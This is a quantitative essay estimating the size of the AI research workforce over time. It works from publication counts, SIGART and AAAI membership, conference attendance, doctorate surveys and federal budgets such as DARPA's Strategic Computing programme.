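Publication counts for the latest years are often incomplete. When Muehlhauser and Sinick searched Google Scholar for "artificial intelligence", they got 66,100 results for 2011 and 52,500 for 2012. Results for "computer science" fell even more, from 247,000 to 163,000. The most likely explanation is that Google had not yet indexed all the newer papers.

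Rising co-authorship can make estimates of the number of researchers too high or too low. Suppose ten people write ten papers a year with two authors each, so that each person's name is on two papers. Later the same ten people still write ten papers a year, but with five authors each, so that each person's name is on five. Dividing the 50 author credits by the old figure of two papers per person would give 25 researchers instead of ten. But if papers have more authors because each one takes more work, a count of papers alone will understate the growth in researchers.

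Unpublished company research is probably the largest gap in recent counts. Companies accounted for 11.5% of the AI publications in 2024 whose affiliation was known. But in 2025 they produced 87 of the 95 models on the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, while universities produced one. The number of company papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. If a company hires a professor and stops publishing the professor's work, the professor drops out of the count but is still doing research. The 11.5% is itself uncertain, because the country of affiliation was missing for 39% of the publications.

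Counting distinct authors also depends on matching names to people. A database may count one person twice if her papers appear under both "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith", or count two people called Wei Zhang as one. Merging different people probably became more common as the number of authors in China grew, since many people there share a few surnames. Double counting is more of a problem over long careers, because researchers may change employer, field or name.

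### More papers per person in 2026

All these conversions assume that the number of papers per researcher changes slowly, which was no longer safe to assume by 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that from 1 October arXiv would accept only two submissions a month from each submitter. Boboris wrote that before AI tools, there was a practical limit to how fast people could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators restricted only submitters who went well above it.

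Submissions to arXiv in all fields rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, or 9.6% a year. They then almost doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, which was 63% more than the total of about 24,700 expected at the earlier growth rate. The number of researchers is unlikely to have jumped that much in two years, and Boboris reported a sharp increase in submissions per author across open-access repositories. If the number of people submitting papers stayed on its earlier trend, submissions per person were also 63% above trend.

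The increase was much greater in arXiv's AI category, where submissions grew more than sixfold over the same two years (Avasthi 2026), and the category's share of all submissions at least tripled. Some of this growth may have come from people choosing the AI category for papers they would once have listed under machine learning, which has its own category. But even if the number of people submitting to the AI category had doubled, each would have submitted, on average, more than three times as many papers.

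Mathematicians' disclosures of AI use show how fast working habits can change. Abrishami (2026) found that 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use in August, up from 4% in April, and that 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The figures count only disclosed use, so part of the rise may come from changes in disclosure.

The cap did not immediately reduce the total. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not its other authors, so large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. If arXiv made no exceptions, at least 21,076 different people submitted papers that month. That is a minimum for the number of researchers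 using arXiv, but it covers all fields and excludes co-authors who did not submit.

Applying the 2024 conversion to 2026 paper counts would make higher productivity look like more researchers. If the same people wrote twice as many papers, the 1.3 researcher-years per paper in the worked example would fall to about 0.67, and using the old figure would double the estimated workforce even though nobody had joined.

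### Growth and level

For the years before AI tools changed how people write papers, publication counts give a better estimate of the ratio of cumulative to current research effort than of either amount. If the number of researcher-years per paper stayed constant, it cancels out of the ratio. The chained growth rates imply that total output from 1965 to 2024 was about 12 times the output of 2024. In The Lens, which includes the rapid spread of AI into other fields, total output up to 2021 was about six times the output of 2021. The ratios differ by only a factor of about two, even though they come from different databases and definitions.

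The total number of researcher-years is far less certain. Multiplying the 344,000 in the worked example by the ratio of 12 gives about 4.1 million up to 2024, but the lowest and highest cases give 0.9 million and 15 million. More complete databases would not narrow that range much, because it comes from uncertainty about how people divide their time and how many papers they write. Narrowing it requires records that count people.

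## What do society memberships and conference attendance show?

Societies and conferences count people directly, and some of their figures date back to the field's early years. But anyone who pays can join or register, so the counts include salespeople, students and curious programmers. They also omit researchers who never joined or attended.

### From Dartmouth to 3,500 members

The field had no regular meeting until 1969, thirteen years after the Dartmouth workshop, when the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) began. It took place every two years. The computer scientist Raj Reddy, who chaired it in 1979, recalled that researchers had no other organised way to get together throughout the 1970s (Reddy (2005), in *The Origins of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)*). Nearly 1,000 people registered for the 1977 conference.

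Growth from the ten people in the Dartmouth proposal to the 1,000 at IJCAI 21 years later works out to about 25% a year, or about 20% counting from the twenty who came to Dartmouth. The number of researchers may have grown at a quite different rate, because Dartmouth's organisers invited a few colleagues for a summer's work, while IJCAI was an open conference that people could attend for a few days.

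Society membership is a steadier measure. In 1966 AI enthusiasts founded SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computer scientists. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh reports that SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its growth sped up from about 19% a year before 1973 to 23% a year after. ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. By 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART, compared with at most one in forty in 1969.

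### The dispute over the first AI winter

SIGART grew fastest during what many accounts call the first AI winter, meaning a period when funding for AI and interest in it fell. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and British support for the field reportedly collapsed. The same year, the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding research without a direct military purpose. The agency had paid for much of the AI work at MIT and Stanford.

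Haigh does not deny that some laboratories suffered, but he argues that the Pentagon's large, informal contracts had gone to only a few places, and that people from those places later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many other universities. He also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s, after growth in its use had stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age for AI.

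The two sides mostly rely on evidence about different things. Budgets and memoirs support the claim that a few leading groups had less money and more conditions attached to it, but they are poor evidence about the size of the whole field. SIGART's membership supports the claim that more people were interested in AI, though a member could be a full-time researcher or a programmer who wanted the newsletter. Membership of an American society is also poor evidence about Britain, where the research council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify ending support for one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh.

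Membership and attendance figures don't measure researcher-years, but a rough calculation shows when total effort would have fallen. Suppose that 400 of SIGART's members in 1973 were full-time researchers at leading laboratories, and that cuts reduced their number to 300 by 1978. The number of other members would then have risen from 841 to 3,200. If these other members spent a tenth of their time on AI research, total effort rose from about 484 to 620 researcher-years annually, or 28%, while membership nearly tripled. Total effort would have fallen only if they spent less than about 4% of their time on AI research, or under two hours a week.

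Haigh's conclusion that the field did not shrink is therefore probably right for the United States, even with severe cuts at the top. But research effort probably grew by less than 23% a year. Haigh called the membership and word counts a first step and suggested also counting students and researchers.

### The peak of 1986

Reddy and other researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 1979, and it held its first conference at Stanford the next year. Marty Tenenbaum, the conference chairman, is quoted in Reddy's history as remembering a trade show of about 16 companies in a single room. Within a few years the show filled Detroit's main convention hall. In *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (2005), Bruce Buchanan, later AAAI's treasurer, attributed the higher attendance, and the income it brought, to the boom in expert systems.

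Research grew too, with AAAI's 1986 conference receiving 817 papers, about twice as many as in 1984 (Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues, 1986). The organizers accepted 187 and rejected any that simply applied current technology. But many people came to the conference to buy, sell or look for work. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that by 1984 the meeting was starting to feel like a trade show, and that anyone with a few months of AI experience could find a well-paid job.

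Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply and reached its lowest point around 1999, according to Haigh's column *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. For 1988, Clancey and Mazzetti reported in *AAAI News* that AAAI had a paid attendance of 5,588, plus 1,731 exhibitor staff from 96 vendors and 185 members of the press. Only 14% of attendees described themselves as research scientists and 8% as deans, professors or teachers. Engineers and managers made up 13% each, and programmers and analysts 10.5%.

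If these percentages apply to paid attendance, about 1,230 attendees were scientists or academics. The number of researchers was probably higher, because a quarter of attendees fell under none of the listed occupations, and the list had no category for students. A more generous estimate counts everyone from organisations in research, education or consulting, who made up 43% of attendees, or about 2,400 people. If the mix was similar in 1986, paid attendance could have fallen by 57 to 78% without any drop in the number of researchers attending.

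Businesses seem to have left the field before researchers did. AAAI's gross profit on exhibits fell from $380,086 in 1987 to $11,093 in 1992, and its profit on tutorials fell from $594,434 to $87,283. Profits fall faster than the number of exhibitors because much of the cost of a hall is fixed. But in March 1993 the treasurer's explanation was that industry had turned to other areas, according to the minutes published in AAAI (1993). Attendance at that spring's research symposium was down only "somewhat".

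Membership fell less than the exhibits business. In 1992 AAAI took in $446,031 in dues, which at the standard rate of $40 would be about 11,000 members. The 1987 accounts list only the profit on memberships, $319,208. At that year's rate of $25, this implies at least 12,800 members, or about 18,000 if serving them cost as much as it did in 1992. On these rough figures, which ignore student discounts and library surcharges, AAAI lost between an eighth and two-fifths of its members in five years. In January 1989 AAAI's council noted that membership was starting to fall and responded by raising dues 60%, which may explain some of the loss.

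Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI faculty moved to other areas in large numbers, but he found that grants became harder to get, which reduced the openings for graduate students and postdocs. The slump may therefore have cut the number of new researchers more than the number already at work, and a conference register does not distinguish between these groups. Haigh also warned that the story of the slump is mostly American and British. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

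### Recovery on a different scale

Attendance had fully recovered by the early 2010s, but it had spread from two general conferences to about a dozen, in areas such as robotics, computer vision and neural networks. This makes the recovery hard to interpret. If the average researcher went to one conference a year in 1986 and two in 2012, the same combined attendance would represent half as many people. On the other hand, far fewer of the attendees in 2012 may have been there to sell expert systems, which would mean that a larger share were researchers.

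Growth in attendance also depends on which conference is counted. AAAI grew by only 13% in 37 years, from 5,588 paying attendees in 1988 to 6,290 attendees in 2025, according to Stanford HAI for the later figure. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which specialists in neural networks preferred to AAAI, grew by 29% a year, from 1,354 people in 2010 to 13,000 in 2019, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). Between 2013 and 2024, NeurIPS attendance rose tenfold, while Stanford HAI's count of AI publications rose two and a half times. Much of the growth in attendance must therefore have come from people who already worked on AI, or from people who never published on it.

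The pandemic broke all these series by moving conferences online. The table gives figures for the last year before the pandemic, the first virtual year and the latest year available. It covers NeurIPS and two other large meetings, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The figures come from NeurIPS, ICML (2026) and ICLR (2026).

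| Conference | 2019, in person | 2020, virtual | Latest, in person | Latest, virtual | In-person growth per year since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 13,000 | 22,823 | about 24,000 (2025) | 2,366 (2025) | 11% |
| ICML | 6,483 | 10,806 | 20,456 (2026) | 2,333 (2026) | 18% |
| ICLR | 2,600 | 5,600 | 7,054 (2026) | 2,900 (2026) | 15% |

Attendance rose by 67% to 115% in 2020 because people could take part without travelling. When NeurIPS returned to a physical venue in 2022, its total attendance was a third lower than in 2020, although the field had not shrunk. Stanford HAI warns that organisers find virtual attendance hard to measure, yet its totals combine virtual and in-person attendance. The in-person figures are more consistent, though not exact. NeurIPS reported about 26,382 registrants for 2025, but its separate figures for San Diego, Mexico City and virtual attendance add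 up to 27,329.

Even in-person growth depends heavily on the last year in the series. ICML had just over 8,000 attendees in 2025, at least 95% of them in person. If the series ended in 2025, growth since 2019 would be about 3% a year instead of 18%.

### Why the ratio to researchers changes

Estimating the number of researchers from conference attendance requires a stable ratio between the two. That ratio depends on how many people can afford to travel, how many the venue can hold, and how many attendees do no research.

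Venue size now limits attendance. ICML sold out for the first time in 2026, and ICML (2026) announced a cap just below the legal capacity of its venue in Seoul. The organisers held some of those places for authors, sponsors and workshop organisers. NeurIPS restricted public registration in Mexico City for the same reason. The 20,456 people in Seoul are therefore the minimum number who wanted to come.

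Attendance depends on a conference's location as well as on the number of researchers. ICLR drew 3,758 people to Kigali in 2023, 6,533 to Vienna in 2024 and 11,137 to Singapore in 2025. AAAI chose Singapore for its 2026 conference, its first outside North America. The programme chairs worried that too few people would travel there for the conference to cover its costs, but they then received more than 30,000 abstracts.

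In the late 1980s, AAAI had about seven paying attendees for every paper submitted (comparing 1988 attendance with 1986 submissions). Attendance in 2025 was about a fifth of the number of abstracts submitted for 2026. The ratio of attendees to submissions fell by a factor of more than thirty as buyers and vendors left, submissions multiplied and researchers gained other conferences to attend.

Society membership has the same problem. Nearly 1,000 people registered for IJCAI in 1977, equal to more than a quarter of SIGART's membership in 1978. In 2025 the conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had about 101,000 attendees in total. If the average person went to one and a half of them, that is about 67,000 different people, roughly a tenth of the 645,000 authors in the worked example for 2024.

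### Attendance, submissions and authors at ICLR

ICLR's figures for two consecutive years show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, in person and virtual | 11,137 | 9,954 | −11% |
| Papers submitted | 11,603 | 19,525 | +68% |
| Papers accepted | 3,704 | 5,357 | +45% |
| Reviewers | 18,325 | 21,674 | +18% |

Total attendance at ICML nearly tripled over the same twelve months. The two conferences cover much the same research, so neither change can reflect the number of people doing it. The jump in submissions is no better a guide to that number, because authors were also writing more papers each. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists 5,096 submissions, about a quarter of the total, as withdrawn.

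Of these figures, the number of reviewers comes closest to a count of active researchers, because organisers choose reviewers for their expertise and each is one person. There were three times as many reviewers in 2026 as people at the venue. The number of reviewers also depends on how many papers need reviewing, so the 18% increase in reviewers may overstate the growth in researchers.

The number of distinct authors was probably higher still. With four authors per paper, the 19,525 submissions had about 78,000 author credits. If the average author appeared on 1.5 to 2.5 submissions, between 31,000 and 52,000 different people submitted work. Even if all 7,054 people who came in person had written a paper, they would make up 14 to 23% of those authors.

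## How many AI doctorates and academic posts have there been?

A doctorate is better evidence that someone does research than society membership or conference attendance, because it takes years of work. Doctorates are also easier to count reliably, since hardly anyone earns two and US dissertation records cover the whole period since 1956. But the number of doctorates measures how many people enter the field, so estimating how many work in it in a given year also requires assumptions about how long graduates stay.

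### Dissertations up to 1995

The National Research Council took its dissertation series, which ends in 1995, from Dissertation Abstracts Online, a subscription database. It published the series only as a graph, without the yearly values or the search terms. The choice of search terms affects the count, especially for the early years. For example, a title search for "artificial intelligence" would miss Carnegie Tech's first AI dissertation, which Allen Newell completed in 1957 under the title "Information Processing: A New Technique for the Behavioral Sciences".

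We can roughly estimate the missing values. If US universities awarded 1,000 computing doctorates in 1995, and 20% were in AI and related fields, the share Muehlhauser and Sinick found for publications, there were 200 such doctorates that year. Steady growth from two in 1957 would then have been 13% a year, for a total of about 1,700 by the end of 1995. With the 10% share for AI alone, the total would be about 1,000.

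### Doctorates since 2010

Two surveys cover recent years. The Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey collects data from North American computing departments about their students and staff, while the US government's Survey of Earned Doctorates collects data from the graduates themselves. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), over 90% of graduates answer the government survey, while an average of 73% of US institutions answer Taulbee.

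Stanford HAI uses Taulbee Survey data to count new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry, academia or government in the United States and Canada. The number fell from 154 in 2010 to 123 in 2015, then rose to 249 in 2019 and 442 in 2024. AI's share of new computer science doctorates at US universities rose from 10.2% in 2010 to 19.1% in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's 2023 report. Inside Higher Ed, reporting on one year's Taulbee Survey, put the share for AI and machine learning at 28% across all North American computing.

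The figure of 442 is too low because departments often don't know where their graduates went. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, which covers 2024–25, reports that departments did not know the type of job for 29% of new computing doctoral graduates. If the share was the same for AI in 2024, the responding departments awarded about 645 AI doctorates that year, including those to the few graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations.

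The government survey's figures differ, partly because its categories changed. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* warns that figures from before 2021 may not be comparable, because the survey adopted a new list of fields that year. "Data mining and machine learning" has had its own figures only since 2022. Doctorates under "artificial intelligence" rose by 44% between 2022 and 2024, from 205 to 295, but the two categories together rose by only 11%, from 464 to 515. Another 1,772 graduates in 2024 chose "computer science", and many of them may have worked on AI.

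| Count for 2024 | Doctorates |
|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" in the government survey | 295 |
| The same plus "data mining and machine learning" | 515 |
| AI specialists with jobs in three sectors, US and Canada (Taulbee) | 442 |
| The same, adjusted for unknown and other outcomes | about 645 |
| "AI software" majors in US degree records (Stanford HAI) | about 6,030 |

The last figure uses a White House list of majors relevant to AI, which includes computer programming and applied mathematics. It is twenty times the first, mostly because it counts people who studied something AI researchers might use. For the middle definition of AI research, 645 is probably the best of these figures, although it omits departments that did not respond and some theses on robotics or vision, which Taulbee lists as a separate specialty.

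### Professors and departures to industry

Universities do not keep a common register of AI professors. CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages* used publications at leading AI conferences to estimate that US universities had at least 900 tenure-track professors able to supervise AI doctorates in 2021. For earlier decades, there is little more to go on than a list of universities. The National Research Council names three universities in the top tier of the Pentagon research agency's AI funding (Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford) and nine in the second. If each of these twelve had three to eight AI professors in the late 1960s, together they had between 36 and 96.

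Records for other countries are even sparser. The National Research Council cites James Fleck's 1982 study of AI's development when it discusses the effects of the Lighthill report, but does not give the number of British academic posts.

Computing faculty grew more slowly than AI publications. In US departments that answered the Taulbee Survey, faculty numbers rose by 43% between 2011 and 2020, from 4,363 to 6,230. Most of the growth came from teaching posts, which tripled, while tenure-track posts grew by 27%. Stanford HAI reports 6,683 faculty in the United States and Canada in 2024–25, including 4,220 on the tenure track, but the method changed, so these figures are hard to compare with older ones.

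AI's share of the faculty has probably risen. CSET cites a study by Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who found that AI, data mining and machine learning accounted for about 18% of open computer science posts in 2019 but 26% of hires.

Researchers disagree about how many professors have left for companies. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, documented what they called an unprecedented brain drain of AI professors between 2004 and 2018. They found that students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. CSET, however, found little evidence that departures to industry had increased. Since 2003, these had made up a steady 11 to 18% of all departures from computing departments, and more professors retired or moved to other universities than left for industry.

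Both findings could be right, because CSET's figures cover all of computer science. Suppose 12 of every 100 departing professors went to industry, and a fifth of those 12 worked on AI. If the number of AI professors leaving for industry then tripled, industry's share of all departures would rise only to 16%, still within CSET's range. CSET's figures are therefore weak evidence about AI professors, though they are good evidence that companies did not empty computing departments.

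Universities also hire from industry. CSET cites a 2020 survey of 105 departments in which 38% had hired faculty from industry and 32% had lost faculty to it. Stanford HAI reports that 13% of new AI faculty in the United States and Canada came from industry in 2019, though the share later fell.

A professor who moves to a company usually goes on doing research, so the move affects an estimate of total research effort less than it affects the university. The larger loss may be the students whom nobody else has time to supervise. Some professors with joint appointments spend 10 to 20% of their time at a company and others nearly all of it, so adding university and company headcounts would count them twice.

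### From doctorates to researchers

To turn a flow of doctorates into a stock of researchers, let D(y) be the number of AI doctorates awarded in year y, r the share of graduates who go into AI research, and L the number of years they stay. The number of doctorate-holders doing AI research in year T is then

N(T) = r × [D(T) + D(T−1) + … + D(T−L+1)]

The calculation below assumes that 60% of graduates go into AI research and stay for 25 years. Some of the rest still work in AI, since many company jobs involve building products rather than doing research. For 2010 to 2024, the calculation raises each year's Taulbee figure by 46%, the same adjustment that turned 442 into 645. For the years between 1995 and 2010, it assumes a slow rise from 200 to 225 doctorates a year.

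The calculation also adds doctoral students. Departments in the latest Taulbee Survey had 19,052 doctoral students and awarded 2,198 doctorates, or 8.7 students per doctorate. This ratio is higher than the usual length of a doctorate in years because some students drop out and recent intakes were large. The calculation uses the ratio for both years and assumes that students and graduates spend 60% of their working time on AI research.

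| Step | 1995 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI doctorates awarded that year | 200 | 645 |
| Awarded over the last 25 years | 1,670 | 7,100 |
| Graduates still in AI research (60%) | 1,000 | 4,300 |
| Doctoral students (8.7 per doctorate) | 1,740 | 5,600 |
| Researcher-years in that year | about 1,600 | about 5,900 |

The 1995 column covers the United States, and the 2024 column adds Canada. On these assumptions, universities there had awarded about 9,700 AI doctorates since 1957, half of them after 2009.

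Students make up more than half of the people in both years, so the assumptions about graduates have a limited effect. The 2024 result would be about 5,100 researcher-years if 40% of graduates went into AI research, and about 6,800 if 80% did. Shortening the assumed career to 15 years gives 5,100, and lengthening it to 35 gives 6,500. Career length hardly affects the 1995 result, because so few people had graduated before 1971.

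The 5,600 students work out to about six for each of CSET's 900 professors, which is plausible for a research group. The 25-year limit may be too strict, since it excludes about a quarter of all AI doctorates awarded up to 2024. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*, only 12% of doctorate-holders in science, engineering and health living in the United States were retired in 2023. The limit is reasonable only if many people leave AI research well before they retire.

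### Researchers outside the count

The estimated effort rose 3.6-fold between 1995 and 2024, or about 4.5% a year, while the number of AI publications rose roughly tenfold. Each person may have written more papers, but much of the difference probably comes from researchers without a North American doctorate in AI.

Some AI researchers have no doctorate. US universities awarded about 95,000 master's degrees in "AI software" majors in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. If one in a hundred of these graduates went into AI research, they would add about 950 people a year, more than the 645 new AI doctorates. Company headcounts include these researchers regardless of their degree.

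Some AI researchers trained in another subject. Bruce Buchanan, who helped to create DENDRAL, had a doctorate in philosophy, and Minsky's was in mathematics. In 2024 US universities awarded 1,932 doctorates in physics and 641 in statistics. If 5% of the physicists and 20% of the statisticians moved into AI, they would add about 225 people, a third of the number who earned AI doctorates.

The largest gap in a series of US dissertations is the rest of the world. Stanford HAI reports the number of doctorates in information and communication technologies awarded in 15 countries in 2023. The United States awarded 2,874, and the nine European countries on the list awarded 4,220 in total, including 1,218 in Britain and 1,004 in Germany. South Korea awarded 585. China, India and Japan are not among the 15. The US series also leaves out everyone who trained in the Soviet Union, where AI researchers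 could spend whole careers without appearing in an American record.

China's absence matters most for recent years. A CSET report projected that China would extend its lead over the United States in STEM doctorates, but that category is far wider than AI. The United States and Canada awarded 35% of the doctorates in the 15 countries. If AI's share of doctorates was similar in all of them, the 5,900 researcher-years for those two countries scale up to about 17,000 for all 15. China produced 29% of AI publications in 2024, and assuming it had the same share of researcher-years gives a rough total of 24,000.

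Even 24,000 is a third of the lowest result from the publication-based conversion for 2024, and a fourteenth of the main one. The missing countries cannot explain so large a gap. Either most AI research now comes from people without AI doctorates, or the conversion credits occasional authors with too much research time, and probably both are true. The 24,000 is therefore best read as an estimate of the field's core specialists.

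Migration also complicates national estimates. Among new computing PhD graduates of US universities whose whereabouts were known, about 93% took their first job in the United States. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. An estimate of US researchers based only on domestic doctorates would miss both the earlier arrivals and this fall.

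### Steadiness and delay

The number of AI doctorates changes slowly in response to fashion and funding. Students who have spent three years on a thesis usually finish it even if funding for the next intake falls, and a department can't double its intake without more supervisors. Between 2010 and 2019, attendance at NeurIPS rose almost tenfold, while the number of new AI doctoral graduates with known jobs rose by 62%. The total number of graduates changes even more slowly. Doubling the number of AI doctorates in 2024 would have added only 9% to the total from the previous 25 years.

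Figures for single years are less reliable. The Taulbee figure rose from 123 in 2015 to 201 in 2016, perhaps partly because different departments answered the survey. The Computing Research Association now reports trends only for 63 departments that supplied complete data every year from 2020 to 2025.

Doctorate counts are steady, but they lag changes in the field by about five years. The deep-learning boom began around 2012, but the number of new AI doctorates did not pass its 2010 level until 2016 or double that level until 2022. The same delay can hide a decline. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that departments awarded 14.4% more computing doctorates than a year earlier but admitted 12.8% fewer new doctoral students. It attributes the extra doctorates to the large intakes of the early 2020s, so the smaller intake of 2025 should reduce the number of doctorates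 around 2030. Counting students as well as graduates shortens the delay, because students are counted when they enrol.

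## What do government budgets from 1960 to 2000 imply about research effort?

Government budgets cover people whom counts of American doctorates miss, such as engineers at companies with research contracts and researchers in Japan and Europe. If B is a programme's budget, a the share that paid for AI research and c the **cost per researcher-year** (a researcher's salary plus overheads, equipment and support staff), the effort in researcher-years is

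E = B × a / c

Published accounts usually give B, but seldom a or c.

### The cost of a researcher-year

Two figures from the 1980s give a rough range for c. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the decade's largest American AI programme, reports that companies lured AI students out of graduate school with salaries of $30,000. Doubling that to allow for overheads gives $60,000, which is probably too low for an average researcher. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that Japan's Fifth Generation project cost $416.54 million and employed around 100 young engineers. If it employed 100 of them throughout its eleven years, it spent about $379,000 per engineer per year. That is probably too high, because the money also paid for building computers.

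A cost of $150,000 is a reasonable middle value for the mid-1980s because it is two and a half times the low figure and two-fifths of the high one. US consumer prices more than tripled between 1965 and 1985, then rose by about two-fifths by 1995. Adjusted for inflation, the cost is therefore about $44,000 in 1965 and $212,000 in 1995. Using the 1985 cost for a 1965 budget would miss more than two-thirds of the researchers that budget paid for.

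### Small programmes in the 1960s

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened a computing office in 1962 and soon paid for most American AI research. Much of the money came through larger programmes. Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, according to the National Research Council. At $44,000 per researcher-year, that third would have paid for about 17 researchers.

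The one-third share depends on what ARPA called AI. J.C.R. Licklider, the computing office's first director, used the term broadly enough to include computer graphics, which few people would count as AI today.

The top tier of ARPA's AI funding included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). If all four received as much as MIT, together they had about $3.1 million a year, or 70 researcher-years. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. If we ignore ARPA's smaller grants, that would put the world total below 140 researcher-years annually, though the limit would be somewhat higher if researchers cost less in other countries.

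### What the cuts of the 1970s did

Haigh dates the restriction on military research funding to 1973, but the National Research Council traces it to the Mansfield Amendment of November 1969. Roland and Shiman write that Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but that the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

Some of the change was in how officials described the work. Larry Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office at the time, recalled stressing AI's possible impact and playing down theory in submissions to Congress, and adding development work to make the research easier to defend. Basic research fell from about 60% of the office's budget in the early 1970s to 42% in 1980. Anyone who counted only basic research would see a large fall in effort, even if many of the same people were doing similar work.

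Accounts differ on how much money the leading laboratories lost. The National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, though DARPA asked for more reports and more tangible results. But Roland and Shiman report that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, cut basic AI research and held the computing office's total budget flat. Inflation would have reduced the value of a flat budget by about a ninth in those two years.

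The effect of the Lighthill report on American funding is also in dispute. According to the National Research Council, the report and a similar American review led DARPA to move money out of robotics, which hurt SRI. But the AI researcher Saul Amarel said that Lighthill had no effect in the United States. Even if money did move from robotics to other AI research, that would have changed what researchers worked on more than how many there were.

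The clearest loss was in speech recognition. In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to the Speech Understanding Research programme. At about $63,000 per researcher-year, that would have paid for 48 people at a time, or about 240 researcher-years in all. The agency had intended to fund a second five years but cancelled them after a dispute over whether the systems had met their goals.

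Some of the work continued elsewhere. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the programme at Carnegie Mellon, joined IBM's speech group in 1975. A government budget series would show the programme ending, but not the speech research that IBM then paid the Bakers to do.

### Federal spending from 1984 to 1988

The best budget data cover the five years after DARPA announced Strategic Computing in 1983. The table compares the National Research Council's figures for federal AI funding with Roland and Shiman's figures for the programme's whole budget. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

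| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research, with Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 | 1,046 |
| Federal AI research, without it | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 | 611 |
| Difference | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 | 435 |
| Strategic Computing's whole budget | not given | 68.2 | 116 | 102.3 | 132 | |

Dividing the two totals by the cost per researcher-year gives the following results.

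| Cost per researcher-year | With Strategic Computing | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 17,400 | 10,200 |
| $150,000 | 7,000 | 4,100 |
| $300,000 | 3,500 | 2,000 |

Doubling the cost from $150,000 to $300,000 halves the result, a slightly larger effect than leaving out Strategic Computing. Together, the two choices change the result by a factor of 3.4.

The budget table also shows that the higher of the two federal series counts nearly all of Strategic Computing's spending as AI. From 1985 to 1988, the difference between the series adds up to $386 million, or 92% of the programme's whole budget. In 1986 the difference equals the programme's budget, even though Congress had set aside $12 million of that year's money for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

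### What Strategic Computing bought

Only about a fifth of the programme's money went to its AI line, which had $19.8 million in 1986 and $22.9 million in 1987. The programme also funded new computer designs, chips, shared equipment and three military applications: a self-driving vehicle for the army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for the navy.

If AI research received a fifth of the $435 million, total federal AI spending in the five years was $698 million, or about 4,700 researcher-years at $150,000 each. The applications also needed some AI research, particularly on computer vision and planning. Raising the share to two-fifths to allow for this gives about 5,200 researcher-years. Both estimates roughly fit the middle definition of AI research, which leaves out hardware, while the estimate of 7,000 is closer to the broad definition.

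Even under the broad definition, some computers are hard to classify. DARPA supported the Connection Machine, a computer with about 65,000 simple processors, because its inventor, Danny Hillis, had designed it for AI. Roland and Shiman describe how the programme's managers later shifted from AI machines to faster machines for scientific calculation. The same project could therefore count as AI hardware in 1985 but not in 1990.

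The lower federal total may also be too high. Roland and Shiman report that DARPA's main computing office had $47 million for AI and robotics in 1987, including money from Strategic Computing, but the National Research Council's tables give $179.5 million for DARPA's AI research that year. Military applications and projects in other DARPA offices probably explain part of the difference. Counting only the $47 million would reduce that year's federal AI spending from $257 million to about $125 million, and the implied effort from 1,700 researcher-years to 830.

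An estimate based on DARPA's planned spending would have been about 40% too high for 1985 and 1986 combined. The plan called for $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, but DARPA spent $68.2 million in 1985 and had $104 million available in 1986 after budget cuts and the Syracuse grant. The cuts did not reduce staff and equipment equally. Carnegie Mellon, for instance, got one autonomous vehicle instead of five.

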